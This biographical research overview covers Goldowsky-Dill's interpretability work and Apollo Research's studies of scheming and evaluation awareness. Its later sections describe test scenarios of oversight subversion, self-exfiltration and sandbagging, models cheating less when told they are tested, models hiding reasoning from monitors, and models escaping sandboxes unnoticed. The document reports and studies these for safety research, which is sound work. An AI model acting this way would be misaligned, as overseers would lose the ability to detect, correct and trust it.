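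*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a post from a research training programme in which Sharkey was a mentor, describes an attempt to explain why an attention head attends to one token instead of another. The researchers trained one dictionary for queries and one for keys, aiming to reproduce the model's attention pattern rather than the queries and keys themselves. They could discard more than 99.9% of the possible query–key feature pairs and still predict the pattern accurately.

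In a comment on the post, Goldowsky-Dill worried that such dictionaries might learn features that "intermix positional and semantic information", making them harder to interpret. They suggested calculating how much of the variation in each feature's activation position explained. If the result was always close to 0% or 100%, the two kinds of information were well separated. Even then, they thought it would make sense to handle position separately, which is easier in models that, unlike GPT-2, don't add it to the activations passed between layers. The comment is undated in the thread, but it appears on Goldowsky-Dill's profile between posts from 29 May and 18 July 2024.

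*Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* gives some support to the advice. At the start of GPT-2 small, position and meaning were entirely separate, though the researchers did not expect this to hold in later layers. But on texts longer than those used in training, the positional features failed badly, and the features for meaning failed too.

### Joint agendas

After the team finished these projects, Sharkey (2024) published candidates for its next ones on 18 July in *A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas*. Apollo Research cautioned that not every member considered every project a high priority, so the list as a whole doesn't show what Goldowsky-Dill thought, but each idea is labelled with the name of whoever suggested it. Several of those marked "Nix" involve transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Goldowsky-Dill wanted better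 transcoders, tools for using them, and demanding tests of the explanations they produce.

They also suggested building toy models of feature splitting. The network may have one continuous feature that an SAE divides into pieces, or many separate features so similar that a small dictionary represents them as one. A commenter objected that these explanations were not really different, because a computer stores every number in discrete steps. Other suggestions followed directly from the May papers. Braun asked how much end-to-end training an SAE would need after standard training, and Bushnaq proposed using an interaction basis to change the axes before training an SAE.

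*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* was a much broader collaboration. The journal version has 29 authors, with Goldowsky-Dill listed seventh. Sharkey and colleagues describe it as Apollo's synthesis of the contributors' views, prepared on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. They add that it doesn't necessarily reflect any individual author's view, so quoting it as Goldowsky-Dill's position would be a mistake.

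### Later work

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced Apollo's method of splitting up a network's parameters, which looks for parts that can be removed on some inputs without changing the result. The paper cites research on degeneracy, an idea LIB had also used, as a direct inspiration. Goldowsky-Dill was not an author, but all five who were (Braun, Bushnaq, Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Sharkey) had been his co-authors in 2024.

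Researchers were also still working to explain attention. In 2025 Anthropic reported preliminary but significant evidence that features can be spread over several attention heads and across layers. In the July list, Goldowsky-Dill and Sharkey had proposed looking for concrete examples of superposition across layers. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explained attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and added these explanations to Anthropic's diagrams of how a model reaches an answer. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) wrote that researchers still lacked tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. Their method looks for small sets of directions in which queries and keys match.

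Researchers have also kept modifying SAEs, for instance to represent hierarchies of concepts or information that persists from one token to the next. But some have become less enthusiastic about reverse-engineering whole networks. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and now judged its methods by their performance on practical test tasks. It encouraged other researchers to do the same.

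## Deception and evaluation research at Apollo

In two detailed LessWrong comments, Goldowsky-Dill is sympathetic to other people's plans to make models more honest, or to catch dishonest ones, by working on their internals, but asks for more evidence than the plans offered.

### Truthfulness or a careful style

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel et al., 2023) described a way to make a model's answers more truthful by altering its activations as it generates them. Goldowsky-Dill posted a summary of the paper and a list of observations in two undated comments. Goldowsky-Dill probably wrote both between 6 June 2023, when Li and colleagues first submitted the paper, and May 2024, the date of posts that appear above the comments on Goldowsky-Dill's profile.

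The paper used TruthfulQA, a set of tricky questions that tempt a model to repeat misconceptions, advertising slogans and the like. As Goldowsky-Dill explained, the researchers gave the model questions paired with answers labelled true or false. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of each attention head and picked the 48 heads whose probes best told true answers from false ones. For each head, they subtracted its average activation on false answers from its average on true ones to get a "truthful direction". While the model answered new questions, they pushed each head's activation a along that direction:

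a′ = a + 15σθ

Here θ is the truthful direction, scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, so this is a very large shift. It raised the Alpaca model's truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%, but Li and colleagues also found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness.

Goldowsky-Dill suspected that much of the improvement came from a change in style. In the sample answers, the altered model seemed humbler, kept closer to facts and avoided the traps in the questions. It might be imitating a careful person who doesn't make claims without good evidence, and the labelled examples would favour that kind of persona, which does well on TruthfulQA. Knowing which facts are true would help a model imitate such a person, but the model wouldn't need a single internal direction that represents truth. Goldowsky-Dill worried that readers would take the paper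 as proof that such a direction exists, but made clear that Li and colleagues had not claimed this.

The comparison with other methods fits the style explanation. Changing the activations worked better than fine-tuning the model on the same examples, but less well than putting examples in the prompt, which is a good way to change a model's style. The grader, a version of GPT-3 trained to judge the answers, was also unreliable. Goldowsky-Dill guessed that it got 10–20% of them wrong. Random mistakes could not produce such a large gain, but a bias towards cautious wording could exaggerate it. None of this rules out a truth direction. A better test would use true and false answers written in the same style, on questions without TruthfulQA's traps.

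Goldowsky-Dill was later first author of *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. ML Anthology lists the paper under the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, with Bilal Chughtai, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn as co-authors.

### Looking for intent that rarely appears

The other comment, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill’s Shortform*, a thread dating from 6 November 2024, is about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Goldowsky-Dill discussed Roger Grosse's sketch of a safety case based on mechanistic interpretability. Under this proposal, a developer would watch for "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. If these were active more than a handful of times after release, the developer would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.

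This creates a practical difficulty. A feature that is almost never active in ordinary use will be almost absent from the data that developers use to find features. Sparse autoencoders and similar methods generally learn only features that occur in their training data, and the usual automated way of labelling a feature needs examples of it being active. Developers would therefore have to look beyond ordinary use, and Goldowsky-Dill went through several ways to do so:

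- They could learn the features on an earlier version of the model, before its safety training, and hope that the same features still work afterwards.
- They could record the model's activations while it reads accounts of harmful behaviour that it did not produce itself.
- They could instruct the model to behave badly. This probably isn't enough for the most serious features, because a safe model should refuse to do catastrophic things even when told to.
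- They could disturb the model's activations until it behaves badly, a technique that had worked for finding deliberately planted bad behaviour.

All of these require that a feature found in artificial conditions is also active when the model does the same thing for real. Goldowsky-Dill thought developers could gather enough evidence to consider this likely, but would struggle to become highly confident.

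Less serious features are easier, because they also occur in harmless situations. A model may lie in a party game or while role-playing a dishonest car salesman. A "deception" feature learned from those lies might also be active when the model falsely says that sabotaged code is safe. Goldowsky-Dill said developers would still need to check this by experiment.

Goldowsky-Dill suggested working through specific cases, such as a scheming model that plants a security hole in the software it runs on, or a monitoring model that colludes with the model it is supposed to watch. Testing a detector would also require realistic examples of bad models. Researchers could make a bad model by corrupting its training data, but a realistic schemer would be hard to build. Developers could wait to catch the first model that schemed against them and study that, which Goldowsky-Dill called "a risky game to be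 playing" and a good reason to work on AI control, which Redwood had taken up. They also co-authored *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), a paper on using evaluation results to make safety arguments about scheming.

### Claude Sonnet 3.7 and evaluation awareness

Models that recognise a test are a problem for safety arguments based on evaluations. Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations*, published on 17 March 2025, looked at how often this happens. According to the contribution statement, Goldowsky-Dill led the project and ran the experiments. Mikita Balesni found an early example and built an earlier version of one of the two measures. Jérémy Scheurer found many more examples and wrote the instructions for the other measure.

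The team used five tests from Apollo's earlier research on scheming. In each, the model works as an agent with a command line and a task that requires it to look through files. It learns about its situation from these files, including that its current goal conflicts with what its developers or users want.

| Test | What the model has a chance to do |
|---|---|
| Oversight subversion | Switch off a system that monitors it |
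| Self-exfiltration | Copy itself to a new server in place of a successor with a different goal |
| Goal-guarding | Rewrite its future instructions to protect its current goal |
| Covert email reranking | Change data and scoring code to serve its own goal instead of the user's |
| Sandbagging | Do badly on an exam on purpose |

Apollo ran the first four, which it calls covert subversion tests, in two versions. In one, it strongly urged the model to achieve its goal no matter what, and in the other it only stated the goal. In the sandbagging test, the model takes a ten-question exam in a subject such as biology or cybersecurity. It finds a document in which the developers say they hope for a low score, because a high one would force them to make the model unlearn what it knows.

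For the main measure, another model read each transcript, including the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts). This grader copied out any passage that showed awareness of a test and gave a verdict. For the other measure, a model read a finished transcript and was asked for its best guess about why the conversation had taken place. The question was open-ended to avoid suggesting the answer, and a grader sorted the replies into four categories: alignment test, capability test, some other test, and real use.

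The highest rate was 33%, in one version of the sandbagging test, and rates in the covert subversion tests were much lower. Four models or model versions that did not write out their reasoning, including Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched off, mentioned being tested in at most 1% of transcripts. They may have noticed just as often without writing it down. For the same reason, Apollo Research called the 33% a lower bound on Sonnet's awareness.

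That description depends on the grader rarely reporting awareness where there was none. Apollo's quick checks suggested a false positive rate below 1%, but only for the covert subversion tests. The original instructions had produced many false positives on the sandbagging transcripts, where the grader had to distinguish the exam from the hidden test of honesty. Apollo rewrote the instructions for that test but gave no error rate for the new version.

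Sonnet also identified the purpose of some tests much more accurately than others. When it recognized the sandbagging test, it correctly identified the choice between reporting its abilities honestly and protecting its goal. In the covert subversion tests, it often interpreted the developers' memo as a test of whether it would stick to its instructions, or as an attempt to manipulate it. Apollo found no case in which it wrote that these tests were meant to check whether it would copy itself or disable its monitoring.

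When asked about finished transcripts, Sonnet almost always identified the covert subversion tests as tests of alignment. The team considered this a noisy measure because small changes in the transcript's format could shift the results. GPT-4.5 was less likely to recognise an alignment test in one text format than in another, while the original Claude Sonnet 3.5 showed the opposite pattern. A reader objected that the question itself might make a model think about tests.

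It was less clear whether awareness changed Sonnet's behaviour. The team thought it very likely did in the sandbagging test, where talk of a test seemed to make the model more honest. But when a reader asked for the numbers, someone who was apparently one of the authors replied that there was no clear difference. Accuracy was lower in the transcripts that showed awareness, mainly because one run reached a message limit and scored zero. There were too few transcripts to settle the question, and Apollo Research had presented the post as work in progress, less rigorous than a published paper.

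Apollo advised developers to check their models' reasoning during safety tests and to give outside testers access to it. In a separate comment, Goldowsky-Dill had pointed out that one product showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. An outside tester with only the summary could miss the passages this study relied on.

Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to tell whether training against scheming has worked. A model that schemes less in tests after training may have become more honest, or better at recognising tests. Goldowsky-Dill worked on this kind of training too. dblp lists them eleventh of 19 authors on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), though that position gives little idea of what they contributed.

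### Evaluation awareness by late 2026

Newer models recognise tests more often. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that by October 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) returned to the subject on 2 December 2026 in a post titled *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

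Goldowsky-Dill is second of the report's eight authors. The first, Jordan Taylor, also worked with them on end-to-end sparse autoencoders. AISI's page gives no affiliations, so Goldowsky-Dill could be on its staff or an outside collaborator. But the report is more than a year newer than the job advertisement that places them at Apollo, which makes it more likely that they have left.

In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. The 96% figure is not directly comparable with Apollo's 33%, because the tests were different and a model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is.

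Anthropic has also looked for evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2's internals, as Apollo once hoped to do for deception. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts, and a judge scored whether the model's internal awareness of being tested had affected a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) noted that 43% of transcripts passed the threshold, up from 32–36% for three earlier models, but complained that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour had changed, or in which direction.

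Two experiments from November 2026 measured changes in behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on the work, which used one artificial task, and called the results very tentative.

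In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared safety tests with similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when watched. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

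The two findings may be compatible, since peralice's sentence also contained a hint about what the benchmark measured. If Hsu and Arnesen are right, Sonnet 3.7's mistaken guesses about the covert subversion tests could have affected its behaviour more than simply noticing them did.

The method Goldowsky-Dill used in 2025 also depends on models writing out their reasoning, which AISI found they increasingly don't need to do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written reasoning that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know a monitor is watching.

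Monitoring only a model's actions has also become less reliable. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. 凤凰网科技 reported that AISI considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning.
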